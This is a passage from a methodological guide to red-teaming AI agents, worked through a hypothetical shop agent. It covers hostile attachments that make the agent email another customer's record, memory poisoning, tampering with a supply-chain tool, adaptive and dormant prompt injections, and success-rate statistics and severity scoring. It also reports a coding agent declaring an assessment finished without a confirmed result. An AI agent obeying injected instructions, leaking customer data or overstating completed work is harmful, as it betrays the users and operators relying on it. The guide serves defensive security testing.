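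Exact matching can miss a disclosure if the agent spells out a phone number in words, encodes it or summarises the record without including the number. A second model can help find these cases among thousands of transcripts, but a person should check the transcripts it flags before the status is settled. The judge in AI-Infra-Guard's model tests receives only the attack and the reply, so it couldn't distinguish a completed refund from a false promise of one. The transcript also contains text written to manipulate a language model, which could influence the judge too.

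The check itself can be faulty. Liang and colleagues run a known attack against each system in their benchmark before using it, to make sure their verification program detects the attack. The shop's assessor can similarly email a canary to the collection address by hand to confirm that the check detects it, then hold an ordinary conversation with the agent to confirm that the check doesn't report a false positive.

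### False alarms from scanners and AI testers

AI testers tend to report too much. Yang and colleagues call over-reporting the main failing of language models that audit code. They use a substantial part of each auditing prompt to describe what not to report, and they add a stage that reviews candidate findings and removes false positives.

The choice of model can affect a scanner's accuracy even when the instructions stay the same. The lab tested its scanner for agent skills (packages that give an agent new abilities) with nine models. The scanner wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless skills with one model and 18.7% with another. The lab designed both the scanner and the benchmark, so these figures may overstate the scanner's accuracy.

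The results would also look worse on a more typical set of skills. The published rates imply that about 70% of the cases in the test were harmful. Suppose instead that a company scans 1,000 skills, of which ten are harmful. Both the model with the fewest false alarms and the model with the most would flag about ten harmful skills, but the first would also flag 12 harmless ones and the second 185. A client who receives raw results from the second model would have to investigate roughly 20 alerts to find one real problem.

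Liang and colleagues separate several measures that vendors often merge into one success rate. In their system, AgentXploit, an analysing agent reads the source code and records candidate attack paths. An exploiting agent then attacks a running copy, using only the channels an attacker would have. Neither agent judges its own success, because a separate program checks for an effect such as a changed file or database, or an outgoing request.

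The system was tested three times on each of 72 publicly known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects and compared with OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on the same model.

| Measure | Result | What it tells a client |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack paths recovered from the code | 71.8% | How much the analysing agent misses |
| Candidates that were valid and in scope | 2 of 5, in one project | How many false leads people must check |
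| Attacks confirmed when the tester already knew the vulnerability | 88.0% | How well the exploiting agent can turn knowledge into proof |
| Attacks both discovered and confirmed | 59.3% | What the whole system achieves unaided |
| The same for Codex with its normal budget | 38.4% | What a general coding agent achieves |
| The same for Codex with a matched budget | 46.3% | How much of the gap comes from spending more |

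The precision figure is the least certain, because the researchers checked every candidate for only one project. Of the other three candidates, one was a real security problem outside the benchmark's scope and two were false alarms. Five candidates are too few to estimate a general rate, but a system that recovers most of the known paths can still waste an engineer's time on false alarms.

A tester's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that a system is safe. Every system in the benchmark had a known vulnerability, yet with its normal budget Codex succeeded in only 83 of 216 runs and declared itself finished without a confirmed attack in 92. It still had budget left in 88 of those 92. Some of these declarations may have meant only that it had stopped looking, but a client who read "assessment complete" and saw no confirmed attack might conclude that the system was safe.

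Liang and colleagues also require the confirmed attack to match a path that the analysing agent reported. Without this rule, the system could identify one flaw, exploit an easier one and get credit for both. Engineers would repair the wrong part if a client's report contained the same mistake.

These results don't apply directly to the shop. The researchers had the full source code and tested before deployment, and 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities came from one project. Only 13 of the 72 began with content that the agent reads from elsewhere, such as a hostile attachment. All the systems ran on GPT-5.1-Codex, which newer models have surpassed. The rates have probably changed since then, but suspecting a path is still different from proving it.

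### What the evidence file holds

The report summarises each finding, and an evidence file lets someone else check it. For each finding, the file should contain:

- the versions of the model, harness, tools and filters, with a hash of the standing instructions;
- the settings, including the sampling settings, permissions and test accounts;
- timestamps from every system involved, with their time zones;
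- each input exactly as the assessor sent it, and the contents of the agent's memory at the start;
- the full trace, covering what the model received, every tool call with its details and result, and any blocked requests, retries and approvals;
- the outcome, with the canary, database entry or other evidence that confirmed it;
- every failed attempt, including earlier wordings of the attack;
- a list of redactions, with the reason for each and the name of whoever holds the original.

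Ordinary logs often lack some of the evidence an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. In another example, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log shows only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules or kept trying until it got round them.

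A missing field can leave a question undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if a shop requires approval for a $300 refund but its logs don't record approvals, the assessor can't establish from them whether any such refund followed the rule. The report should then describe the rule as undecidable, not satisfied. How far to trust the logs also depends on who could have altered them, so the assessor should export a copy and record its hash soon after each test.

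Failed attempts belong in the file because readers can't interpret a count of successes without the number of attempts. "The attack worked 12 times" could describe 12 runs or 4,000. Readers also need to know if the assessor tried 15 wordings and measured only the most promising one.

The file should let another tester repeat the test, but the repeat may not produce the same transcript. The provider may have changed the model, and even an unchanged model's replies vary between runs. Liang and colleagues expect a repeat of their experiments to match the overall rates, but not every step of each run.

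The assessor should redact real people's details, live credentials and anything else that would cause harm if the report leaked. It is best to keep working attack text in a separate file with restricted access and describe the class of attack in the main report. The assessor should leave the canaries visible, because they aren't anyone's real data and they provide most of the proof.

### A rating that became a test

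Coverage of the AI Risk Quadrant shows how easily readers can mistake inference for demonstration. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), published on 3 June 2026, scored 100 agents. Adversa AI, which led the project, sells security testing and protection for agents. Six days later, Tech Times reported in a headline that "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document" (*AI Agents Fail Security Test*, 2026).

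Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes an automated series of AI stages that collects public material, writes a profile of each agent and calculates its scores. People review the outputs that the system flags and approve the final set. The scores reflect each agent's default configuration as its documents describe it, and nobody tested the agents by sending them a hostile document. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that the rating is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit".

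The 11% refers to a position on a chart. Each agent gets an attack surface score from 1 to 10 and a defence score from 0 to 15, and the chart divides agents at 5 for attack surface and 7 for defences.

| | Weaker defences (below 7) | Stronger defences (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger attack surface (5 or more) | 40% | 11% |
| Smaller attack surface (below 5) | 16% | 33% |

On the project's own scale, 44% of the agents have strong defences. The headline leaves out the 33% of agents that have strong defences and also give attackers fewer ways in, which are probably the safest group.

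Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports the project's other prominent number, that 98% of agents have the lethal trifecta. This figure comes from three yes-or-no questions about whether an agent reads untrusted content, can access private data and can send information out. The questions don't cover how well any safeguard limits these abilities, so the figure is useful as a count of agents that deserve a closer look. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a press release, goes much further and calls the 98% "critically vulnerable out of the box".

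Together, the two numbers also undermine the headline. Only two of the 100 agents lack the trifecta, so at least nine of the 11 supposed survivors have it. By the reasoning used to call a single document dangerous, those nine are exposed too.

Tech Times added the word "survive", but Neelou and colleagues had already written that "One hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production", which reads like a test result. The body of the Tech Times article correctly describes the 11% as a position on the chart.

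Another weakness of the defence scores is that they partly measure how much a vendor publishes. Adversa AI gives at most one point for each of five defences when it can only infer them from an agent's design. An agent with five excellent but undocumented defences would therefore score at most 5 and rank among the weakly defended. This is a reasonable way to reward openness, but the resulting low score doesn't show that the defences would fail.

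The rating is still useful as a set of hypothesised risks, because a buyer can use it to choose which agents to examine and what to ask their vendors. Neelou and colleagues also include some of the necessary cautions. They note that most demonstrations of injection leading to harmful actions come from laboratories, while confirmed incidents cluster in the supply chain, and they advise readers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

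### Four findings from the shop

The shop's own report might contain these four entries:

| Finding | Status | What the assessor showed | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1. A hostile attachment makes the agent email another customer's record to an outsider | Validated | The record reached the assessor's mailbox in 12 of 40 runs | How often a better-written attachment would work |
| F2. The agent's database account can read every customer | Validated | The live account could open all records, whichever customer had written in | How an outsider would exploit it, which F1 covers |
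| F3. Text from one customer's ticket persists in the agent's memory | Partly demonstrated | The text remained in memory after the conversation ended | That it changes what the agent does for another customer |
| F4. An attacker takes over the shipping partner's tool | Hypothesised | No step of the attack | Every step |

F1 passes all six questions. The attacker needs only an email address. In each successful run, the agent read the attachment, looked up the second test customer and emailed the record to the assessor's domain. The assessor received the canary phone number, and the harness logged both tool calls. The assessor had checked the staging copy's configuration against the live system's, and restored the copy before every run. The agent never sent the email when given a control attachment without the hostile lines. The evidence file should include the 28 failed runs, because their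 traces show whether the model ignored the instruction or something stopped the attack later.

F2 doesn't need such a series of runs, since database permissions don't vary from one request to the next. The assessor can query the live database for the number of records the agent's account can read, compare this with the total, and then open only the two test customers' records, without looking at real customers' data. A second check the next day gives the same result. This evidence is complete for F2, which claims only that the account has too much access. Listing F2 separately from F1 shows the engineers that anyone who finds a different way to steer the agent could reach the same data.

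The assessor found F3 by accident. While testing whether a ticket could trigger a refund, the assessor noticed a sentence from the ticket among the agent's saved notes. The coverage table had listed the route from tickets to memory as untested. It was the last afternoon of testing, so there was time to repeat the result with a fresh ticket, but not to find out whether the agent would act on the note in another customer's conversation. The harness might keep each customer's notes separate, or the model might ignore them. Calling F3 "memory poisoning leads to fraudulent refunds" would therefore claim an effect that the assessor had not tested.

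The assessor had no permission to attack the partner's systems, so F4 relies on the configuration, which lets new versions of the partner's tool take effect without the shop's approval, and on the postmark-mcp case, in which an update turned a trusted package malicious. Attacks through an imitation of the tool produced no harmful action in the time available. But they tested only hostile shipping results, and an attacker who controlled the tool could also change its description or code.

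### Where to put the unproven risks

A report limited to proven findings leaves out real weaknesses. In the first of Liang and colleagues' three runs, AgentXploit correctly identified the attack path for 52 of the 72 known vulnerabilities, but failed to exploit nine of those 52. A report of confirmed attacks alone would have left out these nine real vulnerabilities, about one in six of the system's correct discoveries. Some clients still want only proven findings, with good reason, because unproven warnings take up engineers' time and an assessor can easily pad a thin report with them.

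Leaving out unproven findings would also hide risks that couldn't be tested within the scope. F4 lacks proof because the shop couldn't authorise the test. That doesn't show that the partner's tool is safe. If the report left F4 out, the person who signs for the residual risk would be accepting a risk they didn't know about.

The opposite policy, a single list ordered by how bad the consequences would be, mixes entries that engineers need to handle differently. It does account for the fact that an attacker may exploit a weakness the assessor didn't have time to confirm, but F1 needs a repair, whereas F3 first needs another half day of testing. A combined score makes such entries even harder to tell apart. Under Adversa AI's method, a factor gains one point if researchers have demonstrated an attack on that agent. A factor with a design score of 3 and a demonstrated attack therefore scores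 4, the same as one with a design score of 4 and no published research, so a reader who sees only the 4 can't tell whether an attack has been demonstrated.

A separate section for hypothesised risks keeps both kinds of information, but busy readers may skip it, so the first-page summary should list the most serious hypothesised risks, with their status, beside the validated findings. To keep the section short, the assessor can require every entry to name a specific route through this system, the reason for suspecting it and a test that could prove it wrong. This rules out entries such as "The agent may be vulnerable to novel attacks". F4 qualifies because the assessor could, with the partner's agreement, publish a harmless altered version of the tool and check whether the shop's harness loads it.

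## How many times to repeat an attack

F1's hostile attachment worked in 12 of 40 runs, even though the assessor restored the test copy and sent the same file each time. The variation comes mostly from randomness in how models generate text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the provider's software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because the model builds on what it has already written, a single early token can determine whether the reply becomes a tool call or a refusal. F1 also needs two tool calls in a row. If the agent looked up the record in half the runs and then emailed it in 60% of those runs, the attack would work in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of runs.

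Setting randomness to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. Providers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. In any case, the assessor should keep the setting that the live agent uses.

### What a rate has to specify

An attack success rate is the share of repeated runs of a defined attack in which the harmful effect occurred. A figure such as 30% means little unless readers also know the attack, the ordinary task the agent was doing at the time, the configuration and the number of runs. For F1, the assessors might write that, in the configuration recorded on the first day, one attachment sent with a question about a late parcel made the agent email out the canary record in 12 of 40 runs.

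The choice of attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Nassi (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, ran two kinds of injection against nine production agents, 30 times each. A plain command worked at most 3% of the time. An instruction that lay dormant until the attacker's chosen trigger occurred worked 43% to 83% of the time. An assessor who tried only the plain command would have called all nine agents nearly safe.

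The configuration matters about as much. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports on tests of 15 models on their own, not as part of an agent. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 88.3% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. Using longer conversations instead of single messages raised the success rate from 18.1% to 73.3% against Gemini 3 Pro but lowered it from 64.9% to 30.9% against Amazon's Nova Micro.

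Readers also need to know the denominator of a success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The second figure is higher because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

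*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measures success by test case instead of by run. It uses Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. An agent that resists 95% of single attempts can still do badly when N is large, so a Success@N figure isn't comparable with a per-run rate.

### The arithmetic

Forty runs are only a sample, and another 40 would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, its limits are

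(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 40, this becomes (0.348 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or about 18% to 45%. If many assessors repeated the experiment, roughly 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks works poorly for small samples, and after zero successes it gives an interval of zero width, as if the assessor had proved the attack impossible.

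Suppose that another attack, a refund through a hostile shipping result, fails in all 40 runs. If its true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 runs, the limit is about 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs is an easy approximation and gives 7.5%.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs needed to show that a rate is below p:

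n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, an assessor needs 299 runs without a success. Many reports call an attack "blocked" after only a handful of attempts.

Small rates also add up, because an attacker can send more than one email. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each email has a 7.2% chance of success, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% per email, 100 emails give a 63% chance. Anyone can send email to the shop's mailbox, so a low success rate is a poor substitute for a check in the refund tool's code.

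### How the sums go wrong

These formulas assume that each run is an independent draw from the population of cases the assessor wants to measure. Forty runs of one attachment are a fair sample of how the agent responds to that attachment, but they give very little evidence of how it would respond to a different one.

If the assessor wants to know about hostile attachments in general, several texts are better than one. Suppose the assessor writes eight attachments and runs each five times. With k texts, m runs of each, and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same text, the total is worth

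n_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. This is essentially the formula for correlated reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5 the 40 runs are worth about 13, and a 30% success rate has an interval of about 12% to 57%. One run each of 40 different attachments would be worth the full 40. Even then, the rate describes attachments of the sort this assessor writes, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything attackers might send.

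The texts also have to differ in more than wording. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers tested both versions against three new attacks. At worst, an attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger set, compared with 11 of 40 against the other.

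The researchers think that the larger collection contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. A gap of 19 to 11 could arise by chance about one time in 15, so the result is a little uncertain on its own, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A client who hears that an agent survived "thousands of attacks" should ask how many different techniques those attacks used. The competition's organisers removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which catches only identical texts, so their 8,648 successful attacks may also include many near-copies.

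Assessors can also inflate a success rate unintentionally by trying several wordings and reporting the best result. Suppose an assessor tries 15 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 10%. About two times in three, at least one wording will succeed in three or more of its ten runs, and the assessor will report a success rate of at least 30%. Assessors can avoid this by choosing the best wording from the first set of runs and calculating its rate only from new runs.

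Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. If the tester then calculates the success rate as one divided by the number of tries, the estimate for an attack with a true rate of 10% will average 26%. The assessor should fix the number of runs in advance whenever the report will state a rate.

### Attackers who adapt

The opposite error is more dangerous for the shop. A fixed list of old attacks measures robustness only to what *AutoPI* (2026) calls a "frozen distribution", and real attackers keep revising their attacks.

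*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed and revised injections on 1,024 tasks for agents that browse the web. Injections replayed unchanged succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker then analyzed why each failed run had failed and revised the text, with up to 64 tries per task, and succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks.

Part of that jump could come from having more tries. If each replay of the original text succeeded independently at the original rate, 64 replays would succeed at least once on about 27% to 93% of tasks, close to what the adaptive attacker achieved. Replays aren't independent, because a text that fails on a task tends to fail on it again, so adaptation probably explains much of the jump. A fairer comparison would also give the unchanged text 64 tries.

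*IterInject* (2026) provides better evidence that the revisions themselves help. Its attacker succeeded in 635 of 992 cases across four models, but only 19 of those successes came from the starting text. If every try had the starting text's success rate of about 1.9%, reaching the same total would have taken around 53 tries per case. The successful attacks took about three tries on average.

Defences have fared badly against such attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) included a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences for cash prizes. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which is a stricter rule than usual. SC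 Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, says that human testers broke all 12 of the paper's defences, but the competition covered only five.

One exception is a defence called SIEVE. *SIEVE* (2025) reports that an attacker who knew the defence's scoring rules and threshold raised the success rate only from 5.94% to 7.5%. But that attacker rewrote each injection just once and could change only its wording, while Chen and colleagues' attacker had 64 tries and could also move the text around the page. The small increase may therefore reflect the attacker's limited effort.

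For an adaptive test, the report should state how many times the attacker could revise its attack and what it could see. It should also give the success rate after one try, after ten and after all the tries allowed, so that readers can see whether the rate was still rising when the assessor stopped.

The whole search also needs repeating, because a search that starts badly may never recover. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive methods three times each on the same 81 pairs of tasks and attack goals. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. On a single path at the shop, one search might find a working attack that the next one misses.

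*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out an adaptive, "isolated-variable" method from a study of 14 models. Isolating a variable means changing one thing at a time. If the shop installs a new model and a new email filter on the same day and F1's rate drops, nobody can tell which helped. Adaptation makes this harder because an attacker who adjusts to each version no longer sends both the same text. The assessor can run the original attachment against both versions to see the effect of the change, then give the attacker the same budget against each to see how much of the improvement remains when the attacker adapts.

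### Benchmarks and competitions since AgentDojo

AgentDojo dates from 2024, and its original attacks are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use its simulated workplace and automatic checks but supply their own attacks. Newer benchmarks cover more of what agents read. Chen and colleagues collected 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of an attacked page and a clean copy as a control. Of these pairs, 32,187 contain injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes Comet, so the collection reflects what one company's agent came across.

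*INFUSE* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line and records the success rate for each injection route, the same breakdown used in the rows of the shop's coverage table. Its attacks are less varied than its routes, because 50 of the 56 released templates add the hostile text at the end of the content and none puts it in the middle. An assessor who borrows a list like this should vary the position of the hostile text.

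*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, in which participants attacked 22 models both directly and through planted content. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. Most of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts, which gives a better idea of the danger than the 3% success rate.

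The later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was narrower, with 41 scenarios covering tools, coding and computer use. It was also stricter, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for.

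That description understates the risk to an agent like the shop's. Someone who emails the shop a hostile attachment also receives the reply, so there is no user to hide from, and attacks that failed in the competition because they were too obvious would still work. The average also mixes beginners with experts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end of the competition, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

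The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds up to August 2026. Newer models resist attacks better. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures from a test by the same organisers, Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 15. If the attempts on Opus 5 were independent, the success rate across 15 would be about 3%, so they were probably somewhat correlated.

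In a separate browser test with extra safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the formula for zero successes, that is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for similar attacks. This is a good result, but it applies to Anthropic's browser set-up, not to the shop's refund tool.

### Choosing the number of runs

How many times to repeat an attack depends on how the client will use the result. Proving that a weakness exists takes the fewest runs, since a validated finding needs only two successes from clean starts. The assessor can stop after the second success, provided the report doesn't present the count as a success rate.

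To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, the assessor needs about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

runs. The worst case is p = 0.5, which is a safe assumption when nobody knows the rate yet. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

Comparing two versions takes more than people expect, because both counts vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

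n = 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The table assumes that each run of the shop's agent takes two minutes, including the reset, and costs 20 cents in model fees.

| Purpose | Runs | Time | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get two successes, with 95% confidence, from an attack that works 10% of the time | Up to 46 | 1.5 hours | $9 |
| Estimate a rate to within 10 points | 97 | 3 hours | $19 |
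| Estimate a rate to within 5 points | 385 | 13 hours | $77 |
| Tell 30% from 10% | 59 per version | 4 hours | $24 |
| Tell 30% from 20% | 291 per version | 19 hours | $116 |
| Show that a rate is below 1% | 299, all clean | 10 hours | $60 |

The fees are small compared with a tester's pay, and a script can run the long series overnight or on several copies at once. Checking the results and writing good attacks take longer. Some agents are much slower or more expensive to run than the shop's. If each run took an hour and cost $20, 299 runs would be impractical, and the report should give the weaker limit supported by the number of runs the client could afford.

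The shop's assessor has half a day for each of 12 paths and should spend most of that time looking for an attack that works at all. Trying 15 different attachments three times each will usually uncover more than trying one attachment 45 times. The assessor should measure rates precisely only for the few findings where the number would change a decision. F1 may not be one of them, because the shop has to repair it whether the true rate is 18% or 45%.

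The 299-run test is worth running when no check in code is possible and the client wants to rely on the model's resistance. The assessor should decide beforehand what happens if one attack succeeds. A plan that allows one success needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and adding runs only after a success in the first 299 would lower the confidence below 95%. If a rule in code blocks the action, reading the rule and testing its edge cases takes less work and provides stronger evidence than either series of runs.

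### Measuring ordinary work as well

The easiest way to bring an attack success rate down to zero is to make the agent useless. If the shop discarded every attachment, F1 would stop working, but the agent could no longer help a customer who sends a photo of a broken vase. Help Net Security reports on PromptGuard, a detection tool that discarded any content it flagged. It blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time during one type of attack.

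Besides the attack success rate, the assessor therefore needs to know how often the agent completes ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it and how often it completes them when its input contains an attack. The second rate can fall even if the attack fails. In the SIEVE test, the adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate by less than two points, but the share of user tasks completed under attack dropped from 43.8% to 38.4%. That drop might be enough for an attacker who wants only to disrupt the shop's customer service.

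Filters also flag harmless material by mistake. When Chen and colleagues asked models to detect injections in web pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. If the shop's emails were similar, a filter like that would hold up about 140 to 150 of every 1,000 harmless messages. Some models also recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

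The assessor can measure ordinary work with little extra effort by including a genuine question in each hostile email, such as where a parcel is. Every run then shows both whether the attack worked and whether the customer got an answer. To measure how well the agent works without attacks, the assessor can send 100 ordinary questions from the shop's old tickets, with the names changed. The same intervals apply, so if the agent answers 95 correctly, its true rate is probably between 89% and 98%.

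## Scoring severity

F1's success rate shows how often the hostile attachment works, but not how much harm it does. An agent that fails in 30% of runs could be leaking a customer's record or misspelling a customer's name. A severity score rates how bad a weakness is on a scale that also applies to other systems. Large companies receive far more reports of flaws than they can read closely, and many set repair deadlines by score, such as one week for anything above 9.

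The shop's engineers could read four findings in an afternoon and don't need severity scores to sort them. The assessor may still have to provide scores because the shop's tracking software, insurer or larger customers require them.

### How CVSS v4.0 works

The most common scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains it. Under the current rules, set out in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the assessor chooses a value for each of 11 fields to produce a base score. Six of these cover impact, and each can be High, Low or None.

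| Field | What the assessor decides | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to get | Anywhere on the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round a security mechanism | Debatable |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Yes |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
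| User Interaction | Whether anyone except the attacker has to take part | No |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three fields) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability where the flaw is | Depends where the system ends |
| Impact on subsequent systems (three fields) | The same losses anywhere else | Depends where the system ends |

The final score comes from expert judgement of relative severity. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them from least to most severe. It then spread the ranking over the available scores, with Low ending at 3.9, Medium at 6.9, High at 8.9 and Critical at 10.

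A base score assumes a reasonable worst case for everyone who uses a product. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding threat fields, which cover whether attackers have an exploit, and environmental fields, which cover other safeguards and the importance of the system. The shop's agent has only one deployment, so the assessor and the shop can fill in these fields together. The report should label the result CVSS-BTE if it includes the threat and environmental fields, and CVSS-B if it gives only the base score. Neither score counts lost money or the number of customers affected; FIRST leaves those to the client.

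### Where CVSS fits agents badly

The biggest problem is that the score doesn't reflect how often an attack succeeds. FIRST says that Attack Complexity doesn't depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements comes closer because it covers race conditions, in which success depends on the timing of events that the attacker doesn't fully control, and the attacker may have to try repeatedly. A model's random choice of words is similarly outside the attacker's full control. But the field has only two values, None and Present, so an attack that works 30% of the time gets the same score as one that works once in 200 attempts. If an attacker emails the shop 200 times and asks for a different customer's record each time, the first attack yields about 60 records and the second yields about one.

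An assessor might argue that the model's training against injection is a security mechanism and rate Attack Complexity as High. If Attack Requirements is already marked Present, this does not change the score. FIRST's method groups the two fields and gives the group only two levels, so marking either field or both has the same effect.

The split between vulnerable and subsequent systems suits agents better in principle, because most of the harm an agent does is to other systems, but the assessor has to decide where the agent ends. FIRST counts a database as part of a product if it serves only that product. F1's leak is therefore an impact on the vulnerable system if the shop's customer database serves only the agent, but on a subsequent system if the database also serves the website, which can change the score. The report should state which boundary the assessor used.

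Analysts could also disagree about the size of the leak. F1 discloses one record at a time, which suggests a rating of Low, but FIRST allows High for a partial leak with a "direct, serious impact". Analysts disagree about such choices even for ordinary software. The US standards agency NIST compares other organisations' choices with its own, using the previous version of CVSS. The choices matched 81.9% of the time in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) and 60.6% of the time in its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026). Analysts have had less practice scoring agents, so they probably agree no more often about those.

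### AIVSS step by step

OWASP designed AIVSS to add what CVSS leaves out. OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent. For example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but an agent with that flaw could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

Version 0.8 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) appears to be the latest. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) gives its release date as 19 March 2026. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026, so an assessor should check for it before using the formula below.

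The assessor starts with a CVSS v4.0 score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The shop's agent might score as follows:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Shop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without a person's approval | 1 | Pays refunds of up to $200 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 1 | Its database account opens every record |
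| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 | An email can lead to a tool call |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | Uses messages and order data |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 | F1 worked in 12 of 40 runs |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | Logs show tool calls but not reasons |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | 1 | Saves lasting notes |
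| Identity | Switches roles or crosses between customers' accounts | 0 | Always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | Changes its own tools, control flow or code | 0 | Has a fixed configuration |

These add up to 6. The next step is to calculate an uplift, which fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

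uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The assessor then adds the uplift and adjusts for any safeguards:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that F1 has a CVSS base score of 7.1. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.69, and adding it to the base score gives 8.8 after rounding.

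| F1 under different assumptions | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit, no effective safeguards | 8.8 | High |
| Theoretical flaw, no effective safeguards | 8.0 | High |
| Working exploit, partial safeguards | 7.3 | High |
| Working exploit, strong safeguards | 5.9 | Medium |

### How well AIVSS separates findings

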